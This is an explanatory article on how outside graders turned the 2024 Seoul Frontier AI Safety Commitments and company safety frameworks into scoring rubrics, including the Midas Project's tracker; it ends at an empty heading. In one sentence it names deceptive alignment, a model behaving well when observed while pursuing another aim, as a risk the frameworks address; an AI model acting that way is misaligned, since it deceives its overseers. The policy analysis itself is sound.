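# How the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments were turned into scoring rubrics

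## What the companies promised in Seoul, and who set out to grade it

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about severe risks from the most advanced AI models. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea co-hosted. Each company promised to publish a safety framework (a policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models) before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to halt work on a model if it could not keep the risk within limits set in advance. The two governments did not appoint anyone to check whether the companies complied. Academics, think tanks and campaigners have since done the checking, for which they had to turn a short diplomatic text and the companies' frameworks into scored questions.

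### The promise

Britain had held the first summit of the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Seoul text covers only "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the full text, has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. In summary:

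| Outcome | Paragraph | What each company promises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Managing risk | I | Assess the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle, including before deployment |
| | II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, is intolerable, and monitor how close its models come |
| | III | Explain how it will choose and apply mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds |
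| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, neither develop nor deploy the model |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of the above |
| 2. Accountability | VI | Keep to paragraphs I–V, with internal governance, named roles and enough resources |
| 3. Transparency | VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details |
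| | VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence |

Paragraphs III, IV and V all refer to the thresholds set under paragraph II, so a company that has set none can hardly say when it would have to stop. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and other "trusted actors" where appropriate.

Paragraph IV ends with the most demanding promise in the document, the commitment to halt. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed it in the UK Government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. He added that a voluntary commitment would obviously need regulation alongside it.

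In the preamble to the numbered paragraphs, the companies also affirm a list of current best practices: red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), information sharing, protection of model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on the world's greatest challenges. These match, in the same order, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House had collected from AI companies since July 2023. A rubric for the White House commitments therefore covers much of the Seoul preamble. Under the preamble, a company's approach to the three outcomes also "may evolve", provided that the company tells the public and gives its reasons.

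### The signatories

TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the first sixteen signatories with their home countries. Nine are from the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China), now called Z.ai.

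Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. The UK Government added them to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The news service MLex (2025) identified them the same day as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. All twenty signed the same eight paragraphs, though their businesses differ widely. Nvidia mainly designs chips, Samsung mainly sells devices, and OpenAI and Anthropic exist to build frontier models.

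### What a safety framework is

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, describe these frameworks as risk management policies intended to keep the risks of frontier AI at an acceptable level. There is no universal standard for "acceptable", so each developer decides for itself. A typical framework has four parts. The company describes how its models could lead to catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. It also explains how it tests for the relevant capabilities, which safeguards it will apply at each level of capability, and who inside the company makes sure the framework is followed.

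The core of the companies' safety policies is an if-then rule. If a model reaches a set capability threshold, the company must apply stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's policy (version 2.2, May 2025) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other companies use the same kind of rule under other names. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". OpenAI has a "High" level, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, which also requires them during development.

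METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and three of the sixteen companies had one by the time they signed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, shortly before the summit. Magic published a framework in July 2024, before its name appeared on the official list.

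METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some of these frameworks lacked parts that the Seoul text calls for. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, and conditions for halting development in eight.

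*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) noted that six of the remaining eight signatories had published nothing that counted: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM and Samsung. METR's earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes IBM as summarising its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung as publishing a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Whether either document meets the Seoul promise depends on how a grader interprets the promise.

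### No examiner

The Seoul text does not provide for a monitor, a scoring method or a penalty. Paragraphs VII and VIII oblige the companies to publish material that an outsider could check, but nobody is required to read it or has the power to act on it.

The UK AI Safety Institute followed up in November 2024 by leading a conference in Berkeley on progress against the commitments. McDermid, a professor at the University of York, reported that the programme included presentations on the frameworks that the major developers were preparing, but the conference was not an inspection. The Seoul commitments also came with no reporting tool like the one for the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, which is also voluntary. The OECD launched that tool in February 2025 as a site where companies can upload accounts of their safety work.

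Voluntary pledges commonly have this weakness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in the American pledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, and they warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. The gap also leaves companies free to soften their commitments. In July 2026, expert reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near a danger threshold, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

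At least one legislature has since added a penalty. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. Under the Seoul text itself, a company that breaks a promise risks only damage to its reputation, and only if someone notices.

### The precedent of 2023

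Outsiders had already graded companies' safety policies once, before the Bletchley summit. On 27 October 2023 six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published safety policies at the British government's request. The same day, the government released a paper of suggested practices as a reference that companies had no duty to adopt (UK Government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, checked the policies against the government's 42 practices. Fifteen researchers divided the scoring, giving 2 points where a company met a practice, 1 where it maybe did and 0 where it failed. They converted each company's total to a percentage of the maximum 84 points, then to a letter grade from A (90% and over) to F (under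 50%). Anthropic came top with 82% and Meta last with 48%. Every company met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers took as a hint that the government had worded it too loosely.

### How a rubric works

That review had most of the parts found in later schemes, and a restaurant inspection can illustrate the terms for them. The inspector carries a rubric, which is a written set of questions, scales and rules for turning her findings into a score. Each question with its own score is an item. "Is there a thermometer in the fridge?" is a binary item because the answer is yes or no. "How well does the kitchen manage its cleaning?" suits a maturity scale, which gives credit for partial progress. For example, a kitchen might score 0 if nobody cleans, 1 if staff clean when they notice dirt, 2 if they follow a written routine, 3 if they also sign a daily log, and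 4 if a manager checks the log.

Aggregation is the rule that combines the items into one score, and it can matter as much as the answers. Suppose that the sheet has three items: the thermometer, a sink for washing hands, and the cleaning scale. Kitchen A has the thermometer and the sink but scores 1 out of 4 on cleaning. Kitchen B has the sink and no thermometer, and scores 4 out of 4 on cleaning. The inspector can then get three different results from identical kitchens:

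| Scoring rule | Kitchen A | Kitchen B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three items, equal weights | 75% | 67% |
| The same, but cleaning counts double | 63% | 75% |
| Cleaning becomes a binary item: "Is there a written routine?" | 67% | 67% |

So A wins, B wins, or they tie, and nothing in either kitchen has changed. (The Bletchley scale has a similar quirk. A company with a "maybe" on all 42 practices would score 50% without clearly meeting any of them.)

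An evidence rule sets which sources count, up to what date, and what happens when the inspector finds nothing. A restaurant inspector who reads only the cleaning manual may well reach a different verdict from one who opens the fridge. Outside graders of AI companies mostly rely on the companies' written policies, which are the equivalent of the manual. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure, which for a restaurant inspection is presumably the chance that the food makes someone ill.

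### Five schemes

On the day the commitments were announced, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, predicted that they would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Four months later, three GovAI researchers had a rubric ready, and other groups followed with their own. Of the five schemes below, only the first is about the Seoul commitments themselves.

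- **Seoul Commitment Tracker.** The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, published it in February 2025, just after the deadline, to grade the sixteen original signatories on whether they had delivered the promised policy and how good it was.
- **The White House study.** Wang and colleagues, at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, published it in August 2025 and scored what sixteen companies had publicly disclosed about keeping their 2023 commitments to the White House.
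- **GovAI's rubric.** Alaga and colleagues proposed it in September 2024 for judging the quality of any company's safety framework, and illustrated it with invented grades for unnamed frameworks.
- **SaferAI's ratings.** Stelling and colleagues, working at the research organisation SaferAI, released the current version in December 2025, which scores the text of the twelve published frameworks against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.
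- **AI Safety Index.** The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the work of a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, appears twice a year, and its July 2026 edition grades the safety practices of nine companies, including Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never signed in Seoul.

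## From the text of the pledge to checklist items

Before a grader can score anything, she has to split the eight paragraphs into questions with one answer each. The first sentence of paragraph I contains three. In AGORA's copy of the text, the companies promise to assess risks across a model's life cycle, "including before deploying" it and, "as appropriate, before and during training". A single item ("Does the company assess risks across the life cycle?") has no clear yes or no answer for a company that tests every model before release and none during training. If the grader writes separate items for before training, during training and before release, that company gets a clear yes on the last, and its other two answers depend on how she interprets "as appropriate".

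The Seoul text has no drafting guide, but two coding rules from *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how companies reword their safety frameworks, carry over well. One ranks obligations from "must" at the top to "may" at the bottom. Under the other, every item in a list after "including" counts because the list fixes the scope of the promise, whereas a list after "for example" only illustrates. Testing before release is therefore compulsory under paragraph I. Paragraph III covers mitigations, "including safety and security-related" ones "such as" changes to a model's behaviour and strong protection for unreleased weights. To pass, a framework has to deal with both safety and security, but a company could use measures other than the two listed after "such as".

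### Paragraph II in full

Paragraph II, on thresholds, has seven requirements in five sentences. Three use "will" and four use "should", which gives a grader some reason to weight them differently.

| Requirement | Verb | Question for the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | will | For each severe risk it names, does the framework set a level at which the risk is intolerable without adequate mitigation? |
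| Assessment of breaches | will | Does the framework describe a test for whether a model has reached each threshold? |
| Monitoring of closeness | will | Does the framework describe a way to measure how far a model is from each threshold? |
| Input from trusted actors | should | Does the company name at least one outside body that advised on the thresholds? |
| Alignment with international agreements | should | Do the thresholds fit the relevant agreements that the company's home government has joined? |
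| Explanation | should | Does the company give its reasons for setting each threshold where it did? |
| Specific examples | should | Does the framework describe at least two situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk? |

Each question involves a choice that a company could dispute. The pledge does not list severe risks, so the item on thresholds relies on the risks that the company's own framework names. As a result, a company passes if it names only biological weapons and sets one threshold for them, but fails if it names five risks and sets thresholds for only four. The grader can fix this by using her own list of risks, but she is then no longer grading against the pledge alone.

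She also has little ground for insisting on one kind of threshold. The definitions at the end of the text allow companies to base thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. So a capability threshold with no probability of harm attached is within the pledge. (The pledge could have been vaguer. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), 17 Chinese developers promised in 2024 to define "realistic safety risk baselines", which need not mark the point where a risk becomes intolerable.)

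The companies promised to "assess" and "monitor", but a framework can show only that they plan to. To check whether a company did so, a grader needs its report on a particular model. Monitoring also requires more than a pass-or-fail test. If a model cannot complete a dangerous task, evaluators know that it is below the threshold, but not whether the next version will be. A series of increasingly difficult tasks, or an alarm level set below the threshold, would give them some warning.

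The item on trusted actors requires a name because otherwise a sentence like "we consulted external experts" would be enough. The pledge still doesn't define "trusted", so a company might count a consultancy it pays. The pledge includes home governments only "as appropriate", so a company that consulted a university but not its government can still pass.

Alignment with international agreements is close to useless as a checklist item, at least for the first round of frameworks. The day after the companies signed, countries had only "set the ambition of developing proposals" for discussion before the Paris summit, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Older treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, have no thresholds for AI models, so no company could fail the item and it would not separate good companies from bad ones. Once an agreement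 with thresholds exists, the same company threshold could pass in one country and fail in another, because each company is held only to agreements its own government has joined.

The reasons and the examples are the easiest to check because they are either in the document or not. The table has two situations because the text uses the plural, "specific examples". On a yes-or-no item, however, "we chose this level after careful discussion" gets the same mark as a page of argument.

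The last sentence of the Seoul text is more useful to a grader than its place among the definitions suggests: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." It allows her to mark down a vague threshold by the companies' own standard. Zhu found a good test case at Google DeepMind. One version of its framework put a research and development threshold at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and a later version put it at "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Suppose that evaluators find that a model speeds up research to 2.5 times the 2020–2024 rate. Under the old wording the model has clearly reached the threshold. Under the new wording the evaluators first have to agree on which years count as historical and how much is substantial. (The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".)

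A grader could turn the sentence into an item such as "Given the same test results, would two competent evaluators agree on whether the model had reached the threshold?" But the sentence leaves open who should be able to make the assessment, so a company could answer that its own staff can, using internal definitions that nobody else sees.

### What counts as a promise to halt

Besides the promise to halt, paragraph IV requires "explicit processes" for a model that reaches a threshold, and allows further development and deployment only if the company judges that the remaining risk will stay below it. A company can keep the promise about processes without making the one about halting. For instance, a framework might have staff inform the board, run more tests and strengthen the safeguards, with no point at which work stops. A grader therefore needs several items for this one paragraph:

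- **Process.** Does the framework list the steps that the company will take when a model reaches a threshold?
- **Condition on development.** Does the framework allow further development only if the company judges that the remaining risk will stay below the threshold?
- **Condition on deployment.** Does the same condition apply to release?
- **Halt.** Does the framework contain the promise to stop?

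Development and deployment need separate items because a company could block a model's release but keep training it, which would meet only half of the promise.

The halt item can be written in at least two defensible ways. One version tests for a statement: "Does the framework state that the company will neither develop nor deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below its thresholds?" The other tests for a mechanism: "Does the framework name the finding that triggers a halt and the person or body that decides on it?"

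The two items can give opposite results, as two invented companies show. North's framework has one sentence on the subject: "If we cannot keep a severe risk below our thresholds, we will not develop or deploy the model." South's framework has no such sentence, but it includes a rule that if a model passes a certain virology test before the matching security measures are in place, the chief safety officer stops all work on the model until they are. North passes the statement item and fails the mechanism item. South does the reverse, though a lenient grader might pass it on both.

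The statement item has the advantage of sticking to what the companies promised, since paragraph IV doesn't mention a decision-maker. But any company can pass it by copying a sentence out of the pledge. The same paragraph supports the mechanism item by requiring "explicit processes", and paragraph VI supports it by requiring named roles. The mechanism item also fits the companies' own if-then rules, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a key part of their frameworks. North's sentence gives a response but barely specifies a trigger. Stelling and colleagues complain that vague commitments in the published frameworks make it hard to predict what a company will decide, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word, and North's sentence has the same fault.

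The mechanism item also has drawbacks. It penalises a company that has named the decision-maker only in an internal document, and if the rubric also has an item on roles under paragraph VI, the company loses points twice for the same omission. Scoring the statement and the mechanism as separate items seems better than choosing between them, because a reader can then see which one a company lacks.

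The promise is ambiguous in two places, which affects both items. "In the extreme" could mean that halting is a last resort, or that a company need halt only for the very worst risks. The first reading fits the sentence better, because the condition for halting follows immediately: "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". But "cannot" may mean that nobody knows how to build the safeguards or that they would cost too much, a difference that will matter to a company under pressure.

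When a company defines its threshold as a capability, safeguards cannot literally bring a model back below it. A filter that blocks dangerous questions makes misuse less likely, but the model behind it is as capable as before. The company's framework therefore also needs a standard for how strong the safeguards must be at that level of capability, and a grader should look for the halt trigger in that standard.

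*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the halt promise as a strong pre-commitment that ensures preventing an emergency takes priority over commercial pressure to deploy. "Ensures" is too strong, because the company itself judges how much risk remains and whether any mitigation can deal with it, and commercial pressure can influence both judgements.

### What an outsider can check

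Some parts of the pledge can't be checked from published documents, and an outsider would have to talk to staff or read internal records. It is unclear what anyone would look for to check paragraph V.

| What a grader needs | Parts of the pledge |
|---|---|
| A published document | Plans for risk assessment (I); thresholds, reasons and examples (II); the approach to mitigations (III); processes and the halt promise (IV); named roles (VI); the part that outsiders play (VIII) |
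| Inside access | Whether the company follows its own framework and gives the work enough resources (VI); whether it shares confidential details with governments (VII); whether it had good grounds for withholding them from the public (VII) |
| A standard that the text lacks | Continual investment in the ability to manage risk (V); contributions to best practice, standards and science (V) |

Paragraph V commits companies to invest continually but doesn't specify an amount, a baseline or a period. A company could meet it by hiring one more safety researcher each year or by spending a tenth of its revenue on safety. One requirement is more specific: the investment "should include processes to assess and monitor the adequacy of mitigations". A grader can turn that into a fair checklist item, such as "Does the framework provide for checks on whether the safeguards still work?"

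A reader checking a company's framework against paragraph VI can see that the company has a chief safety officer, but not how many staff the officer has or whether anyone listens to the officer. Inside access would only partly solve this, because a grader with the staff list would still need a benchmark for "sufficient", which the text lacks.

Confidential sharing under paragraph VII is simpler in principle, because a company either gave its government the details or did not. But outsiders will not know unless the company or the government discloses it. A rubric scored from public documents therefore measures whether companies talk about their contacts with government.

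Paragraph VIII is easy to check, and the words "if at all" make it easy to pass. A company that writes "no outsiders take part" has fully complied. Many graders will want to give credit for actual outside review, with good reason, but an item that does so measures good practice rather than compliance with the pledge. A rubric that includes both kinds of item should label each, or a company that complied may appear not to have.

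### Hedges, exceptions and the right to change

"As appropriate" appears four times in the numbered paragraphs, twice in paragraph I and once each in II and VII. It does not appear in paragraph IV, so it gives companies no way out of the promise to halt. (Companies add hedges of their own when they write their frameworks.)

The pledge asks companies to assess risks during training "as appropriate", so a company that does no such assessment can reply that it was not appropriate for this model. The pledge leaves that judgement to the company. A grader who ignores the phrase and fails the company is applying a stricter standard than the pledge, but if she accepts every such reply, no company can fail. A better item is "Does the company either assess risks during training or give a reason for not doing so?" The text offers some support for this item, since paragraph VII obliges companies to be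 open about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, and a decision to skip a step is arguably part of that.

Paragraph VII has its own exception, which lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company decides whether the exception applies, and a grader cannot check that decision without seeing what the company withheld. For example, if a company publishes nothing for the item "Does the company publish the results of its tests for biological weapons capability?", the grader cannot tell whether it ran no tests, has results that would help a terrorist, or has results that would merely embarrass it before a product launch.

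One fix is for the checklist to ask whether the company lists what it has withheld and on which ground, much as a government department marks redacted passages. The pledge does not explicitly require such a list, but a company could provide one while revealing little confidential information.

The exception applies only to information about how a company carries out the commitments. It does not cover the promise to publish a safety framework, which appears in the preamble without an exception. So a company that withholds some test results may well be within the pledge, but graders can reject commercial secrecy as a reason for publishing no framework at all.

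The broadest loophole is the preamble's provision that the companies' approaches "may evolve". A company that deletes its promise to halt and publishes its reasons, as the preamble requires, might claim that it has kept the pledge. It would have a decent case against a grader who replied that only the method may change and that paragraph IV still binds. The preamble refers to "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)", which suggests that the eight paragraphs are themselves the approach and only the three broad outcomes are fixed.

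The provision does at least yield a testable question: "When the company revised its framework, did it publish an account of the change, with reasons?" Zhu's figures suggest that most companies would meet the requirement to publish an account, though the accounts are often poor. Of nineteen revisions to the published frameworks, fifteen came with some account from the company, and the four without one were all xAI's. In the eight revisions where Zhu compared an account with the text line by line, readers could not have fully identified 64% of the material changes from the account, or 30% on a more lenient count. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Language models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu coded independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The broad result still matters for the checklist item, because a company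 can give honest reasons for a revision in general terms and leave readers unaware of which commitments it has removed. A grader who wants a list of changes can cite the duty to be open about them, but a company could fairly reply that the pledge doesn't mention a list.

### Two pledges from 2026

Zhu counts a change to a commitment as material if it alters the scope, the trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what happens as a result. The same features matter to a grader, who can test little in a promise that omits most of them. The Seoul text is vague, but it specifies more of these features than a reader might expect, as a comparison with two later voluntary pledges shows.

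On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of six Seoul signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The external auditor requirement is better for graders than paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, because they can check whether a company has an auditor, whereas a company can pass paragraph VIII without any outside review.

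Dates followed in December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Each of these can be scored as met or missed. The board committee is harder to score, since the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, and a company that misses the date can say that it aimed to meet it. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, notes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies for breaking public promises.

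The accord is much weaker on substance. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no standards for the auditor's qualifications or independence, no test methods, no duty to publish the audit reports, and no rule for what the board committee must do about a serious problem. None of the four layers includes a threshold or a promise to halt. An outsider could confirm that a company has hired an auditor by December 31 but learn nothing about what the auditor found. Under the Seoul commitments, an outsider can read the company's rules in detail but has no auditor to confirm that the company follows them.

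The Dumfries House Principles give a grader far less to work with. The Ditchley Foundation published them on 4 December 2026, after talks convened by King Charles III. LaCasse lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories and says it is unclear how binding the principles are. The Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* quotes one of the ten, that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design". If that were a checklist item, each company could simply say it agreed.

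Two of the principles in ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) are more concrete. One requires rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm, which resembles paragraph I of the Seoul text. But as ABC Color reports it, the principle sets no threshold at which a capability becomes unacceptable, doesn't require companies to publish anything, and specifies no consequence if a test goes badly, so almost any testing programme would pass. The other keeps humans responsible for decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone medical care or liberty. An inspector could investigate those decisions, but mostly in armies, courts and hospitals rather than at the companies that signed.

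## The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Seoul Commitment Tracker grades companies against the Seoul pledge itself. Tyler Johnston, executive director of The Midas Project, launched it on 10 February 2025, the first official day of the Paris summit and the day the companies' safety frameworks were due. It covers the sixteen original signatories but not the four added three days before the launch.

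The Midas Project is a non-profit founded in early 2024, and most of the people in its campaigns are volunteers. According to its fundraising page, it takes no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors or from their leaders, which removes one conflict of interest. But it campaigns publicly against companies that it thinks are cutting corners, so it is not a neutral examiner, and readers have some reason to ask how it arrived at its grades.

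### Two results for each company

The Midas Project treats the Seoul pledge as a promise to adopt a "red line" policy, its term for a safety framework with thresholds. The home page describes the tracker as an assessment of "progress across the five key components". The tracker gives each company a verdict on each component and a letter grade for the quality of its policy.

The home page does not name the five components. They may correspond to the five paragraphs under the pledge's first outcome, on managing risk, which would suit the "red line" label, but the matching number could be a coincidence. The possible verdicts are fulfilled, partial and unfulfilled, according to a second-hand copy of the tracker on the Longterm Wiki. These labels are less certain than the overall results, which The Midas Project announced itself.

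### The results of February 2025

The Midas Project (2025) published its totals in a press release on 19 February:

| Result | Signatories, out of sixteen |
|---|---|
| Fulfilled every component | 6 |
| Fell short on at least one component | 10, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI |
| Received an F | 6 |
| Received the best grade, a B- | Anthropic |

The release says the ten companies "failed to publicly fulfill every component", meaning that each missed at least one component, though some may have fulfilled most of them. Because fulfillment had to be public, a company would get no credit for an excellent internal policy, which is fair enough for a promise to publish.

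If no company with an F had fulfilled every commitment, four companies fell short without getting an F. xAI was probably one of them, since its February framework was only a draft. The Midas Project later found that xAI had missed its own deadline for the final version (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*).

The six Fs most likely went to IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Those are the six original signatories for which METR later listed either no framework or, for IBM and Samsung, only a substitute. If so, an F on this tracker mostly records a missing document. (Whether it is a fair grade for a firm that builds no frontier models is a separate problem.)

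The group also praised many of the policies, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for addressing risks that safety experts have warned about: biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while pursuing some other aim.

### Full compliance and a mediocre grade

Six companies fulfilled every component, but none of them got a grade above B-, because the letter grade measures how good the result is and not just whether the company did what it had promised, which is what the verdicts measure.

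The Midas Project found the thresholds vague and "non-comprehensive" across all companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. That would include the six that fulfilled every component. So a company could set vague thresholds and still get the verdict "fulfilled", unless the five components leave out thresholds, which would be odd for a "red line" promise.

As an example, the whole framework of an invented company, West, reads: "A model poses an intolerable risk if it could greatly help someone make a biological weapon. We will test for this before release and add suitable safeguards. If the safeguards are not enough, we will neither develop nor release the model. Our chief safety officer is responsible for this policy, and we will report on it every year."

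West has a threshold, a test, a plan for safeguards, a promise to halt, a named role and a promise to report. A grader who checks only that each part is present would have to pass it. But "greatly help" could mean almost anything, "suitable" sets no standard for the safeguards, and cyberattacks are missing. Vagueness and gaps in coverage are the two faults that The Midas Project found.

Suppose West replaces "greatly help" with a measurable result, for example that access to the model raises the share of biology students who complete a set laboratory task from 10% to 40%. None of its verdicts would change, because it already had a threshold, but its letter grade ought to go up.

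The Midas Project grades quality separately, so a company that only copies sentences from the pledge passes but still looks bad. Readers can also use the two results to distinguish a company that broke its word from one that did the minimum to keep it.

The line between the two results is a choice, though. The pledge requires that an assessor be able to tell whether a model has breached a threshold, so a stricter grader could treat a vague threshold as falling short of the pledge and mark that component partial. If every company's thresholds were as vague as The Midas Project found, none of the sixteen would then have fulfilled everything. The tracker's figure of six therefore depends on treating vagueness as a flaw in quality rather than a failure to meet the pledge.

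### When a company adds a disclaimer

Disclaimers are harder to score than omissions because the policy contains the required statement but also qualifies it. Two companies published policies with such disclaimers around the deadline. Meta promised to protect certain models against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

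Both worried Johnston. He thought Meta's phrase reduced the promise to something the company will do if it suits the company, which is how companies decide everything anyway. He argued that with a disclaimer like that, Meta could safely promise a million dollars to anyone who asked. He also suggested that nothing in the Seoul text lets a company drop its promises when others do worse or when keeping them is bad for business.

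There is no such passage. The nearest is the preamble's provision that approaches "may evolve", which AGORA's copy attributes to the "evolving state of the science". A company can therefore change its approach if it learns that a safeguard doesn't work. High costs and careless rivals are not developments in the science, so the provision offers Meta and Google little justification.

There is still a decent case for counting Meta's language as fulfilment. Under Paragraph III, companies commit to explaining their approach to mitigations, and Meta has explained its approach, including the limits. Every company's security budget is limited, so one that promised protection at any price would probably be overstating what it will do. If graders penalise Meta for admitting this, other companies will learn to leave the admission out. Meta's disclaimer is also narrow. The same sentence strictly limits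 access to a small number of experts, and on a natural reading the disclaimer applies only to the protections against hacking and theft.

Paragraph III contains no "as appropriate" or similar hedge, so Meta added an exception that the companies had not agreed on. The word "commercially" also makes the promise impossible to check. An outsider might be able to judge whether a security measure is technically feasible by seeing whether other organisations use it, but only Meta knows the costs, margins and plans that determine whether it is commercially practicable.

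The grade should depend on what Meta would do if the protection were too expensive. Paragraph IV requires a company to stop if it cannot keep the risk below its thresholds. If Meta would stop, the disclaimer does little harm, because Meta would go without the model as well as the protection. If Meta would carry on with weaker protection, the disclaimer cancels the promise in exactly the case the promise was meant to cover. A grader should therefore read the disclaimer together with the company's halt commitment, and give full credit only if the halt still applies when the obstacle is money.

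Google gives a serious reason for its disclaimer. Some mitigations lose much of their value to society if only one company adopts them. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each independently has a 20% chance of having its model stolen. The chance that at least one model gets stolen is 67%. If one company pays the full cost of making its own model perfectly secure, that chance drops only to 59%.

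The argument weakens when one company is ahead. If only one company has a model that dangerous, securing it cuts the risk from 20% to zero. Google is one of the companies most likely to reach a threshold first, and at that point no rival would have a comparable model to steal. Google's text also applies the reasoning only to "certain mitigations", while its disclaimer about adoption covers the framework's protocols generally. For example, Google learns something useful from testing a model for dangerous capabilities, whatever its competitors do.

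If all sixteen companies made their safeguards depend on what the others did, they could all adopt them or all wait, and either outcome would be consistent with every framework. Having sixteen companies make the same promise on the same day was presumably meant to prevent this. Google's wording, "may depend", also doesn't specify how many rivals would have to act, which ones, or how similar their protocols would have to be, so nobody outside Google could tell whether the condition had been met.

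Johnston thought it was good for companies to state their intentions publicly, and that doing so might help turn the practices into law later, but he didn't consider an intention a commitment. He compared the disclaimers to Anthropic's openly non-binding list of the safeguards it expected to use at ASL-3, a stricter set of protections for more dangerous models. If Meta and Google meant something similar, he had no objection, but he wanted them to label it as non-binding.

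A three-way scale can capture this position, because "partial" can mean that a company has stated a plan without binding itself to it. Google's disclaimer seems to warrant a "partial" on every component it covers, since it makes the whole set of protocols conditional. Meta's seems to warrant one only on security, and perhaps not even there if the promise to halt holds. With a yes-or-no item, the grader would have to treat both companies either like Mistral AI, which had published nothing, or like a company that had made the promise without conditions.

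It is less clear how the tracker dealt with the two phrases. The Midas Project listed Meta among the companies that fell short, but its press release does not connect that result with the disclaimer or place Google in either group.

### How the letters came about

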